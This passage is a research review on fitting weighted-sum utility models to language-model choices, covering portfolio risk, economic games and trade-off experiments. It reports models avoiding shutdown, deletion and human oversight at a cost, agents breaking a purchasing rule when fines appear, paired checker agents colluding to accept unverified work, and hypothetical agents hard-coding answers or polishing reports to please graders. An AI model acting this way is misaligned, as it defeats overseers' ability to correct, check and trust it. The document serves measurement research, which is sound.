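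Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences, since the models answered questions about hypothetical worlds and their answers had no consequences. A model might rank outcomes consistently in such a questionnaire and still act on different priorities when doing a task.

### Reading utilities from a model's internal scores

For some models, we don't need to estimate choice shares from repeated trials. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that softmax is exactly the logit choice formula. If a model must answer "A" or "B" with a single token, the gap between the two logits is the gap in utility multiplied by a scale factor.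 For open-weight models, whose internal scores anyone can read, one run gives the exact log-odds.

They studied investment choices in 12 models. Each question offered two portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation, and the researchers fitted the utility

V = μ − k·R,

where μ is the expected return in percent and R is μ² plus the squared standard deviation. This is a weighted sum with two terms, and k is the exchange rate between them. A positive k means that the model is averse to risk. A second number, the scale, measures how strongly the logits respond to V and so plays the part of precision.

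All 12 models were risk-averse, with k ranging from 0.003 to 0.011. Two of them show why weights and precision need to be separated. Google's Gemma 4 (31B) had a k of 0.0045 and a scale of 1.48, while Meta's Llama 3.1 (70B) had a k of 0.0048 and a scale of 0.16. Suppose each chooses between a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 20% and one with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10%. The first portfolio's utility is higher by about 2.4 points for Gemma and 2.2 for Llama. The fitted models predict that Gemma picks it 97% of the time and that Llama, when it gives one of the two permitted answers, picks it only 59% of the time. The two have almost the same exchange rate between return and risk, but a modeller who looked only at the shares might conclude that Llama is much more risk-averse.

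For the seven open-weight models, the two-term sum explained 89–98% of the variation in the logit gaps, partly because the researchers had selected pairs with large differences in return and risk. On randomly drawn pairs, the figure fell to 48–71%, although k changed by no more than about 12%. Logits contain no sampling noise, so the unexplained variation comes from something missing in the formula. For some models, the wording of the question affected k more than the choice of pairs did. Presenting the same portfolios in a compact list reduced k for Llama 3.1 (8B) from 0.0091 to 0.0002, while k for Gemma 4 barely changed.

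Other checks gave mixed results. When one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk than its rival, every model gave it a higher probability, and cycles were rare. But adding a third portfolio that was worse than both often changed the odds between the original two, which should not happen under the logit model. On the study's index, a score of 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.12 for Gemma 4. Weights fitted to pairs may therefore mispredict choices from longer lists.

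Buchanan and Foster also tested the method on models whose weights they knew. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) so that the logit gaps would match utilities with k set to 0.0001 in one copy and 0.0045 in the other, then estimated k from new questions. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both are close but more than three reported standard errors from their targets, even though Buchanan and Foster report that the targets fall inside the 95% confidence intervals. The test shows that the method can recover a weighted sum deliberately trained into a model, but it gives no evidence that ordinary training produces one.

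These estimates come from answers that the models gave without reasoning first. When four of the models explained their reasoning before answering, k fell by almost half in two of them and rose by about a quarter in the other two. An exchange rate estimated from the logits of an immediate answer may therefore be wrong for an agent that reasons at length before acting.

### Conflicting motives in three games

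Abels and colleagues come closest to fitting a weighted sum of conflicting motives to a language model's conduct. Their models played games in which earning more could mean leaving less for another player, widening the gap between the two players or damaging the environment. The utility of a finished game is

U = m·[(1 − a)·own + a·other] − q·|own − other| + e·env,

divided by 10 to fix the unit. "Own" and "other" are the two players' total earnings in tokens, which here are the games' currency, and "env" is the environmental outcome. The material weight m covers both players' earnings, and the altruism share a is the part of it that goes to the other player. A positive q means that the model dislikes inequality and a negative q means that it likes it. To separate the weights from precision, the researchers required m, the size of q and e to add up to 1.

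Suppose a model has m = 0.5, a = 0.2, q = 0.2 and e = 0.3. One outcome gives it 40 tokens and the other player 20, with no effect on the environment. Before the division by 10, this outcome is worth 0.5×36 − 0.2×20 = 14. Another outcome gives the model 32 tokens and the other player 28, with an environmental benefit of 10 units, and is worth 0.5×31.2 − 0.2×4 + 0.3×10 = 17.8. The model prefers the second outcome even though it receives fewer tokens. It values one environmental unit at e/m = 0.6 tokens of material payoff.

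As with the drive for accurate grading discussed earlier, the level of inequality follows from the levels of two other drives. To estimate its weight separately, the researchers gave the players unequal starting sums and unequal returns, which changed how the gap between the players related to their earnings.

Environmental units were another problem because they came from different quantities in different games. The researchers calculated the best and worst attainable outcomes in each scenario and rescaled the environmental effects to match the range of the players' earnings. For example, if one player's earnings could vary by 40 tokens, the other's by 60 and the raw environmental outcome by 25 units, they would double the environmental effects so that they varied by 50, the average of 40 and 60. They then tried stakes of zero, half, one and two times this size. This resembles range normalisation,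 but it changed the numbers that the models saw. The weights remained free, so the researchers didn't assume that a model values an environmental unit as much as a token.

Each of the three games lasted one to five rounds. The other player was a scripted partner that followed a rule described in the prompt. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor, but it returns more than one to the two players together before any adjustment for unequal returns.
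- In the collective-risk game, the players risk losing part of what they keep, and harming the environment, if their joint contributions fall below a threshold.
- In the common-pool game, the number is how hard a player exploits a shared resource. Too much exploitation lowers everyone's returns and can destroy the resource.

A poor move in such games may reflect bad planning instead of bad values. The researchers therefore estimated five features of decision-making together with the weights:

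- precision, as in the logit formula;
- a discount on later consequences;
- the probability of planning only one round ahead;
- a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous move;
- a lapse rate, the probability of picking a move at random.

Low precision and lapses both make an agent's choices noisier. Low precision mostly causes the agent to confuse options of similar value, whereas during a lapse it is as likely to pick the worst option as the best.

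The researchers tested three open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B from Google, Muse Glimmer 30B from Meta and Qwen 3.8 27B from Alibaba. They built 500 scenarios for each game and ran 100 of them ten times to measure how noisy the choices were. The models played under 24 persona prompts, each describing different priorities in words. In one, for example, the researchers told the model to care about its own material payoff and the environment but not about other people's payoffs. They translated 23 of the personas into target weights. The other had no target because it described caring about none of the outcomes. The models also played without a persona as a control.

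#### Questionnaires did not predict play

The models also answered 15 sets of one-off questions, most of them from behavioural economics, about dividing money or giving it up for an environmental cause. Without a persona, all three models appeared generous. Their answers implied roughly equal weights on their own payoff and another person's, and a high weight on the environment.

In the games, the same models gave almost all the material weight to their own payoff. The environmental weight was close to zero for all three models in the common-pool game, and for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game.

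Poor planning can't fully explain the discrepancy. The researchers used the weights estimated from the questions to predict moves in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan. In every game, every model earned more for itself than those weights predicted. This is a reason to be cautious about any utility function fitted only to stated preferences, including those that Mazeika and colleagues found.

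The fitted weights describe the models' choices, whatever the reason for them, and don't show that the models are selfish. Tokens in a game don't benefit a language model, and the prompt presents the game as a task, so the model may just be trying to do well at it.

#### How well the weights matched the instructions

Under the personas, the estimated weights broadly followed the targets. The correlation between them was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 for the questions. The method was better at detecting extreme priorities than at measuring the balance between moderate ones, as these average estimates show:

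| Target weight | Average estimate from games | Average estimate from questions |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality, −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Inequality, 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Material payoff, 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Material payoff, 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

In the games, personas with material weights of a third and a half produced almost the same average estimate. Either the estimation or the models could be the cause, since each persona described its priorities only in words and a model may not act on "care strongly about both" as an exact half. The same persona could also produce different weights in different games. When models were prompted to care only about the environment, their average environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

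#### Predicting new choices

To test whether departures from the targets were real, the researchers fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios and used it to predict choices in the rest. They compared the full model, which had fitted weights and decision-making features, to simpler versions.

The full model generally predicted choices better than a version that assumed the target weights and perfect play. It also predicted better than a version that kept the target weights but fitted the decision-making features, by a smaller margin that was statistically significant on every measure in all three games. The AI models' choices therefore departed systematically from the instructed priorities, and errors in planning and consistency didn't fully explain the departure. Fitting the weights while assuming nearly perfect play also gave worse predictions than the full model, which suggests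 that it is useful to fit both the weights and the decision-making features.

The comparison supports fitting the weights instead of assuming them. It doesn't test a weighted sum against an if-else model, because all of these versions use the same utility formula.

The researchers then used a model fitted to one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. In most comparisons, the fitted model's most probable move matched the actual move at least as often as that of a perfect player with the target weights. This held for every prediction of the collective-risk game. The fitted model was slightly less accurate than the perfect player only when predicting the common-pool game for Qwen and when predicting the public goods game from the common-pool game for Muse. Models fitted to the collective-risk game predicted the other two games best, perhaps because that game combines features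 of both.

This result is encouraging, but the perfect player is a weak baseline. It gives almost no probability to any move except the best one, so it scores badly whenever a model makes a small mistake. The researchers also transferred the decision-making features with the weights, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the weights alone.

The motives in the persona experiments came from prompts, and drives that come from training might behave differently. A prompt states the priorities at the start of every game, whereas a trained drive may depend on cues that resemble training and may have no clear description. The control condition is closer to a test of trained drives, but the researchers had no known weights there to compare with their estimates.

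### Three ways to get the wrong weights

#### Correlated scores

If the grade rises whenever more tests pass, the data determine the combined effect of tests and reward much better than either weight alone. One half of the data might give weights of 12 on tests and 3 on reward, while the other half gives 4 and 11. The usual warning signs are this instability, wide margins of error, and estimates that move in opposite directions. The model's predictions may still be good on new data with the same correlation, but they will fail on contrast cases that separate the two drives.

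The remedy is to choose better options before collecting the data. Buchanan and Foster used an algorithm to select 680 of 13,596 usable pairs of portfolios, so that return and risk varied widely and as independently as possible. In the public goods game, Abels and colleagues made contributions help the environment in some scenarios and harm it in others, so concern for the partner and concern for the environment sometimes favoured opposite moves.

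#### Order effects

A model may favour whichever option comes first. Suppose the honest fix leads hard-coding by 1.0 point, precision is 1, and the first position adds 1.4 points to either option. The honest fix then leads by 2.4 points when it comes first and trails by 0.4 when it comes second, so the model is more likely to pick the first option in both orders.

If the modeller always lists the honest fix first, the position bonus inflates its apparent lead to 2.4. Averaging its lead in log-odds over both orders gives (2.4 − 0.4)/2 = 1.0, the correct figure. Buchanan and Foster use this correction for the logits of open-weight models. Averaging the choice shares instead understates the lead. The model chooses the honest fix 92% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, and the average of 66% implies a lead of only 0.66.

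Their results also show that order effects are strongest in close choices. Across the seven open-weight models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices that required a trade-off and 42% of choices between portfolios of roughly equal utility. Close choices are the most informative about the weights, so a test on easy choices can miss order effects that make the estimated weights badly wrong. Asking for reasoning increased the position effect in all four models where they tried it.

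#### Planning errors that look like values

Suppose a token contributed in the public goods game returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.7 to the partner, and the partner copies the model's previous move. Contributing one more token costs the model 0.4 tokens now but earns it 0.7 in the next round, when the partner also contributes one more, so a completely selfish model that plans ahead will contribute. A modeller who assumes that the model considers only the current round will conclude that it gives at least 36% of its material weight to the partner, because that is the smallest share at which contributing would be worthwhile.

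The opposite error is also possible. A selfish model that looks only one round ahead won't contribute. A modeller who assumes the model plans perfectly can't explain the refusal by selfishness, and may infer that the model wants its partner to lose.

Such errors show up when the number of remaining rounds changes. If the apparent generosity disappears in the final round, when no later reward is possible, it was probably strategic. Adding planning to the utility model, as Abels and colleagues do, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A low contribution can still reflect little concern for the partner, planning only a few rounds ahead, or heavy discounting of future rewards, and they acknowledge that fitting all the parameters together doesn't guarantee a unique answer. One-round games avoid this ambiguity because the AI model has no later rounds to plan for.

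## Predicting and testing trade-offs between two drives

Fitted weights should let a modeller predict how an agent's choices change as one incentive grows. Under a weighted sum, an agent that cares about both its user and its grader may compromise, shifting gradually from one to the other, or it may switch suddenly. Which happens depends on how each term grows and which options the agent has.

### Dividing effort between two drives

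Suppose a coding agent has a fixed amount of effort to spend. It puts a share x into a real fix and the rest, 1 − x, into pleasing the grader, for example by polishing its summary. Let wh be the weight on helping the user and wr the weight on reward. If each drive's score rises in proportion to the effort, the total is

U = wh·x + wr·(1 − x) = wr + (wh − wr)·x.

A sloping straight line is highest at one end, so the agent puts all its effort into the fix if wh is larger and none if wr is larger. With a weight of 1 on help and 1.01 on reward, it puts no effort into the fix, even though the weights are almost equal.

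Effort often has diminishing returns. The first hour on a program may remove its worst fault, while the tenth only tidies the code. Square roots are a simple way to represent this:

U = wh·√x + wr·√(1 − x).

The agent now gains by moving effort between the tasks until a little more would add the same amount to either term, which happens when

wh / (2√x) = wr / (2√(1 − x)).

Squaring both sides and solving for x gives

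x = wh² / (wh² + wr²).

At equal weights, half the effort goes into the fix. When reward has twice the weight, the fix's share falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If logarithms replace the square roots, the share is x = wh/(wh + wr), which is less sensitive to the weights. The table shows the share of effort that goes into the fix.

| Weight on reward ÷ weight on help | Linear terms | Square-root terms | Logarithmic terms |
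|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1 | Any split | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Square roots and logarithms rise so steeply near zero that the agent never abandons either task. With a gentler curve, it may abandon one. If the terms are wh·log(1 + x) and wr·log(2 − x), the agent divides its effort only while neither weight is more than twice the other, and beyond that it ignores the weaker drive. Returns may also increase with effort, as when tampering with a grader achieves little until the job is nearly finished. Compromise is then the worst choice. If both terms are squares with a weight of 1, an even split totals 0.5, while putting all the effort into either side totals 1.

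How the agent splits its effort doesn't show whether the diminishing returns come from the work or from the drive. One agent might value every point of user benefit equally but gain fewer points from each extra hour. Another might gain points at a steady rate but value each further point less. If a better tool made the returns on work constant, the first agent would put all its effort into one task, while the second would still divide it.

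### A compromise that no weights select

Agents often have to choose from a short list of finished options, without being able to set x freely. Suppose a coding agent has these three, with both drives scored from 0 to 10:

| Option | User benefit | Grader score |
|---|---|---|
| Full repair, careless report | 10 | 0 |
| No repair, polished report | 0 | 10 |
| Partial repair, fair report | 4 | 4 |

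For any positive weights a and b on the two scores, the two extreme options total 10a and 10b, and the compromise totals 4a + 4b. The extremes average 5a + 5b, and at least one of them must be as high as that average, so at least one extreme beats the compromise.

This happens even though neither extreme is better than the compromise on both drives. If the compromise scored (6, 6), it would have the highest weighted sum whenever each weight was between 40% and 60% of the total. The problem is well known in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several goals at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) reviews that field and notes that fixed weighted sums can't represent every efficient trade-off.

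An agent that picks (4, 4) is therefore not maximizing a weighted sum of these scores, but it may still have an additive utility. If each term is the square root of the score and the weights are equal, (4, 4) totals 2 + 2 = 4 and each extreme totals about 3.16. The modeller can test this explanation on new options. The square-root agent should also prefer (3, 3) to either extreme, because (3, 3) totals about 3.46, but it should prefer either extreme to (2, 2), which totals about 2.83.

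### How noise smooths a switch

When an agent has only two options, it can't split the difference, and a noiseless weighted sum predicts an abrupt switch. Suppose an honest fix leads hard-coded answers by 5 points, and someone offers a bonus for hard-coding. The agent should hard-code once the bonus is worth more than 5 points to it. Under the logit rule, noise spreads this switch into an S-shaped curve:

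| Value of the bonus | Share hard-coding, no noise | Share at a precision of 5 | Share at a precision of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | Under 0.1% | 12% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.7% | 27% |
| 5 | Tie | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 99.3% | 73% |
| 7 | 100% | Over 99.9% | 88% |

The three agents have the same drives, weights and switching point, and differ only in how consistently they choose. The steepness of an agent's curve therefore doesn't show whether, or how carefully, it weighs its drives.

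Averages can also make all-or-nothing choices look like a compromise. If an agent spends an average of half its effort on the fix, it might be dividing its effort equally in every run, or putting all of it into the fix in half the runs and none in the others. The modeller has to look at individual runs to find out. Similarly, if the agent switches sharply at a different point for each wording of a task, pooling the wordings produces a smooth curve that doesn't match its behaviour under any of them.

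### An early test with pain and pleasure

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in which one incentive rises step by step. They adapted the test from animal research, where scientists might observe how much cold an animal will tolerate for better food. The models they used are now old, but later researchers copied the design.

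In their text game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Its stated goal is to maximise points. In the pain version, picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain". The researchers varied the pain's intensity from 1 to 10 in one set of prompts, and from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" in another. In the pleasure version, picking 2 brings a feeling of pleasure. The pain and pleasure exist only as words in the prompt. They tested nine models, with 50 runs at each intensity.

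A weighted sum makes a simple prediction here. Options 3 and 2 differ by one point and by the pain. If a point is worth p to the model and each level of pain costs c, option 3 leads option 2 by p − c·i at intensity i. If we ignore option 1, which is never the best choice, the log-odds of picking 3 are λp − λc·i, where λ is choice precision. They reach zero at

i = p/c.

Precision cancels out of the switching point, which therefore measures the exchange rate between pain and points. A switching point of 5 would mean that five levels of pain offset one point. The slope of the curve is less informative because it depends on both the weight on pain and precision.

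Without any pain or pleasure, all nine models took the 3 points in all 50 runs. Four of them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Command R+) made at least one clear trade-off, in which most responses switched once the pain or pleasure became intense enough. On the numerical pain scale, each extra level cut GPT-4o's odds of taking the 3 points to about a fifth of their previous value and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to about a sixteenth. Only Command R+ made trade-offs on both scales for both pain and pleasure.

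Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity but nearly always preferred points to pleasure. A weighted sum can reproduce both patterns if the mildest pain outweighs one point and the greatest pleasure weighs less than one. Strict priority would also fit, as would a habit of rejecting any option that mentions pain. Choices that stay the same at every intensity can't distinguish between these descriptions, because they only set a limit on how much pain or pleasure weighs against points.

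Keeling and colleagues discuss several explanations for the irregular results, including that safety training may have taught some models to avoid anything that resembles self-harm. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three quarters of runs when the pain was "extremely intense", and some of its refusals cited self-harm. But it refused in fewer than a tenth of runs when the pain was "excruciating", which suggests that it didn't rank the words as the researchers intended. Command R+ also avoided "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain. If a model misunderstood the scale, a modeller who assumed the intended order would wrongly conclude that its preferences were unstable.

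The models may also have been imitating how people respond to pain. This doesn't in itself undermine a model of behaviour, because an agent that reliably imitates a trade-off also makes it. But if the imitation depends on the word "pain", the exchange rate won't help predict choices about anything else.

### Eight models and six incentives

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain and pleasure with events that could happen to an AI system. In five versions of the game, picking 3 led to less GPU power (the processing capacity the model runs on), restricted capabilities, a shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion. In the sixth, picking 2 led to free time. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, taking 50 samples at each of 11 intensities from 0 to 10.

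This gave 48 combinations of a model and an incentive. In 23 of them, intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choice, and in about a third the switching point fell within the tested range. The researchers then sorted the curves by their size and shape:

| Category | Combinations | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1 | A large, gradual change in one direction |
| Threshold | 4 | A clear change in one direction, often abrupt |
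| Weak | 17 | A significant change that met neither standard |
| No trade-off | 26 | No significant change, or a very small one |

The paper treats the top two categories as coherent preferences. The abstract gives their share as 10.4% of combinations (5 of 48), but the introduction gives 8.3%, which would be 4 of 48, and mentions seven models instead of eight. The detailed results support the 10.4%.

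#### Problems with the categories

Several of the responses classified as "weak" had very large effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always picking 3 to never picking it as capability restrictions grew more severe, and its effect size was the second largest in the study. Its curve counts as weak because it reversed direction at some point, as all 17 weak curves did.

Sampling noise alone can easily cause such reversals. A curve counts as adaptive or threshold only if none of its ten steps moves the wrong way. If a model's true share is 90% at two neighbouring intensities, shares measured from 50 samples each will move the wrong way about 43% of the time. A noisy agent with a stable exchange rate would therefore often be classified as weak. A better test would fit the logit curve and check whether the measured shares depart from it by more than sampling error.

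The line between gradual and abrupt curves has a similar problem, because a small increase in precision can move an agent's curve from one category to the other. For example, if an agent has a switching point of 5 and there is no sampling noise, the study's definitions class its curve as gradual when its log-odds fall by 1 per level, but as a binary switch when they fall by 1.5.

The effect size also depends on where the switch occurs, because it compares intensities 0–5 with 6–10. As the chance of deletion rose, both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always picking 3 to never picking it. Sonnet switched near the middle of the scale and had an effect size of 2.89. Opus switched as soon as there was any chance of deletion and had an effect size of 0.58.

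The only adaptive result was Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to capability restrictions. But the prompt for that incentive appears to contain a copying error. It describes the ends of the scale as "no shutdown time" and "the longest shutdown imaginable", so it isn't clear how the model interpreted the intensities. Gemini did respond differently to the two incentives, with a switching point of 5.15 for capability restrictions and 0.49 for shutdown.

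#### What is deletion worth?

The deletion prompts are the easiest to turn into exchange rates, because their intensities correspond to probabilities from 0% to 100%. If certain deletion costs D points, an agent that maximises expected utility should give up the extra point when the probability exceeds 1/D. These are the rates implied by the fitted switching points:

| Model | Chance of deletion at the switching point | Implied cost of certain deletion |
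|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Between 0% and 10% | More than 10 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 9.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 2.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Between 40% and 50% | 2–2.5 points |

In the last three rows, the models may have treated the prompt as a puzzle with no real consequences. That is more plausible than the literal reading, in which a model would accept certain deletion for three extra points in a game where points have no use. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not carry out the scenarios.

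Sonnet's switch near 50% also fits a simpler rule of avoiding deletion when it is about as likely as not. The researchers would have needed to vary the points to distinguish this rule from a trade-off. If option 3 were worth 4 points instead of 3, a weighted-sum agent that values each point equally would tolerate twice the risk, while an agent with a fixed 50% rule would still switch at 50%. Neither this study nor the one by Keeling and colleagues varied the points.

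*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in bargaining games, varying the payoff for rejecting an offer. Only one model set its acceptance threshold where the payoffs implied it should be. Two moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, and two moved them the wrong way. One accepted every offer, even when this meant taking 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40. Another showed a threshold only when the payoffs changed, and then placed it where people usually do instead of where the payoffs required. A switching point observed under a single set of payoffs therefore can't show whether a model is making a trade-off or repeating a remembered threshold.

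#### The final-round test

Mikaelson and colleagues considered another explanation, in which the models' only drive is to score points. A model that expects more rounds might avoid deletion because it couldn't score afterwards. On this instrumental hypothesis, the aversion is a means to more points and doesn't need its own term in the utility model.

To test this, they added the sentence "This is the FINAL round of the game" to every prompt. If the models were protecting future points, their aversions should have weakened. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed. GPT-4o became less averse to losing GPU power but more averse to oversight, for which its switching point fell from 7.34 to 3.82. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the 3 points less often in the final round, the opposite of the prediction.

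The researchers found partial support for the hypothesis only in GPT-5, whose response to capability restrictions lost statistical significance. But its slope changed only from −0.20 to −0.16, and they took 10 samples at each intensity instead of 50. With so few samples, even an unchanged slope would have had a p-value of about 0.06, so the evidence that GPT-5 was protecting future points is very weak.

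Overall, the results count against the idea that concern for later rounds explains most of the aversions. But the original prompts never mentioned other rounds, so the models may not have expected any, and the new sentence might have introduced the possibility. The test also doesn't rule out that a model avoids deletion to serve some goal outside the game.

### Other sources of graded curves

A smooth curve can appear even when there is no incentive to weigh. In an experiment described in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a language model not to use a particular word. The more likely the word was without the instruction, the more often the model used it anyway. In the fitted logistic curve, the violation rate rises from about 5% for a word with almost no chance of appearing to about 45% for one almost certain to appear. Nobody offered the model anything for breaking the instruction,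 so the curve reflects the strength of a verbal habit.

The same experiment shows how averaging can make a model look far more predictable than it is. The logistic curve explained 93% of the variation between the averages of five groups of prompts. For single responses, it scored only about 0.17 on an equivalent measure, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The conversation itself can also shift a trade-off. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) measured how steeply seven models discounted delayed rewards. A sentence about pressure raised the discount rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold as a follow-up in the same conversation. With the follow-up, 87% of the paired conversations moved toward the immediate reward. The study attributes most of the pressure effect to a conversational cue. If a researcher raises an incentive step by step within one conversation, a model may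 likewise infer that it should change its answer. Mikaelson and colleagues avoided this by starting a new conversation for every choice.

Flat curves are just as ambiguous. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found that offering money hardly changed average accuracy across 23 models, which was 68.1% without the offer and 68.6% with it. The models may not care about money, may not have believed the offer, or may already have been doing their best. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models responded to incentives built into a task's scoring, but that stating an incentive in the prompt wasn't enough to make them act on it. Some of the 26 curves in the study by Mikaelson and colleagues could therefore be flat because the models ignored incentives that were only stated.

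### Can selection alone produce graded choice?

Brennan and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an agent might make graded choices without weighing its drives. They imagine many copies of an agent choosing between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces a fixed number of new copies, and the others produce none.

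Suppose the environment rewards the task action 80% of the time. If every copy always takes that action, the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. If a share f takes the task action, the lineage grows in proportion to f in some generations and 1 − f in the others. Apart from a constant, its average logarithmic growth is

0.8·log f + 0.2·log(1 − f).

This is the effort-splitting problem with logarithmic terms and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the best f is 0.8. Each copy then succeeds 68% of the time (0.8×0.8 + 0.2×0.2), compared with 80% if it always chose the task, but the lineage survives and grows faster in the long run.

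Brennan and colleagues show that selection can lead to this result without learning. In a population of many lineages, each with its own fixed f, the lineages that fit the environment multiply, and under suitable starting conditions the population's average f approaches 0.8. They therefore derive graded choice from selection alone, though selection only picks among lineages that already mix their actions in fixed proportions.

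The result also depends on strong assumptions. Always choosing the task would be best if the environment rewarded each copy independently, or if copies that wrongly chose the task still left at least 20% as many new copies as successful ones. In the paper's experiments, small neural networks trained by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded actions moved toward always taking whichever action was rewarded more often. That training is closer to how developers train language models than the selection process is. The paper leaves open whether real language models match reward frequencies.

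The selection explanation and the weighted-sum model make different predictions. Under selection, how often an agent chooses the task in a given situation depends on how often the environment has rewarded that choice there. In a weighted sum, it also depends on how much is at stake. A modeller could raise the stakes in a familiar kind of situation without changing how often each action earns a reward. A weighted-sum agent whose utility depends on the stakes would then shift toward the task, while an agent that only matches reward frequencies would not.

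### Paying an agent to break an instruction

The most direct test of obedience against reward would raise the reward for breaking an instruction in small steps, keeping everything else the same. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest experiments vary a penalty, switch a reward on and off, or increase what the model gives up by behaving safely.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the role of a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required them to buy from certified vendors, but the cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers varied the fine for breaking the rule in four steps, from no mention of a fine to a likely audit with a fine of $7,200.

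In a simple weighted sum, a fine makes the violation less attractive, so compliance should rise or stay the same. When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement without mentioning a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the researchers added an "unlikely" audit and the smallest fine, $2,400, seven models complied less often, contrary to the prediction, and the other five stayed at 100%. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Across more than 6,000 violations in the whole study, the models mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning 96% of the time, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the failures.

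Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres in which a fine for late pickups made parents late more often, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. If mentioning a fine weakens a model's drive to follow the rule for its own sake, its weights aren't fixed. But a weighted-sum model with fixed weights might also explain the behaviour. Without information about enforcement, an AI model may expect serious consequences for breaking the law. Learning that an audit is unlikely and the fine is small would lower the expected penalty, which changes a score but not the weights.

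The modeller could separate these explanations by stating in every prompt that audits are unlikely and varying only the fine. In the experiment, the fine and the chance of an audit rose together. Cost-benefit reasoning also doesn't fully explain Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour. When the prompt described the rule as optional but warned of a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, the model complied only 18% of the time, even though the expected fine was far larger than the savings.

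In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) turned the reward for breaking a rule on and off. Pairs of agents checked each other's work, and the rule allowed them to accept it only after seeing a complete log. The logs were too long to send, so obeying the rule meant rejecting everything. A reward of 10 points for each correct verdict favoured accepting, since the work was usually right. Agents that never received the reward followed the rule, but rewarded pairs came to accept each other's work.

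Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models and then withdrew the reward. After a notice that the reward had stopped, both agents still accepted in 56% of episodes for GPT-6-Luna, 97% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Wiping the agents' memories brought the figure to zero for all three. With the reward at zero, the agents' behaviour therefore depended on their history, so no single curve relates violations to the current reward.

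An unexplained penalty of 10 points for each violation also had little effect. The test was fairly mild because the penalty only cancelled the reward for a correct acceptance. Still, an agent with any positive weight on the rule should have followed it once the points were equal, provided it understood the penalty. A weighted sum could explain the continued violations if experience had changed the agents' beliefs. Cahyono suggests that they had learned to treat a summary as enough evidence. To measure the effect of the incentive alone, a modeller should begin each trial with an empty memory.

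*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a stepwise design. Its experiment raised the private cost of a query that could produce a safety warning and tracked how often agents made unsafe choices. In a version that held the partner's behaviour fixed, the rate of unsafe choices never crossed 50% for Muse Spark 1.1 or Fable 5, so the experiment found no switching point for them. However, it measured how much private cost agents would accept to be cautious, not what reward would make them disobey.

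Brennan and colleagues have proposed training an open-weight language model on tasks that pair a goal with a rule, and measuring how often it breaks the rule as the value of the task rises. To test for a weighted sum, the modeller should also vary how much a violation harms the user. Suppose an agent starts breaking the rule at a bonus of 5 when the user loses 2 points, and at a bonus of 8 when the user loses 4. If the terms for the bonus and the user's loss are linear and the rule has a fixed weight, the agent should require a bonus of 11 when the user loses 6. An agent that breaks the rule for any bonus above 5 would switch at the same bonus regardless of the user's loss.

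## Predicting behaviour when the stakes become large

Predicting that an agent will need a bonus of 11 means extending a straight line one step beyond the data. Many worries about advanced AI involve much longer extrapolations, from coding tasks to situations in which a system could take over a company's computers or a large part of an economy. If the weights are fixed, which drive determines the choice in such a situation depends on how fast each term grows as the stakes rise, and ordinary tasks provide little evidence about that.

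### How fast each term grows

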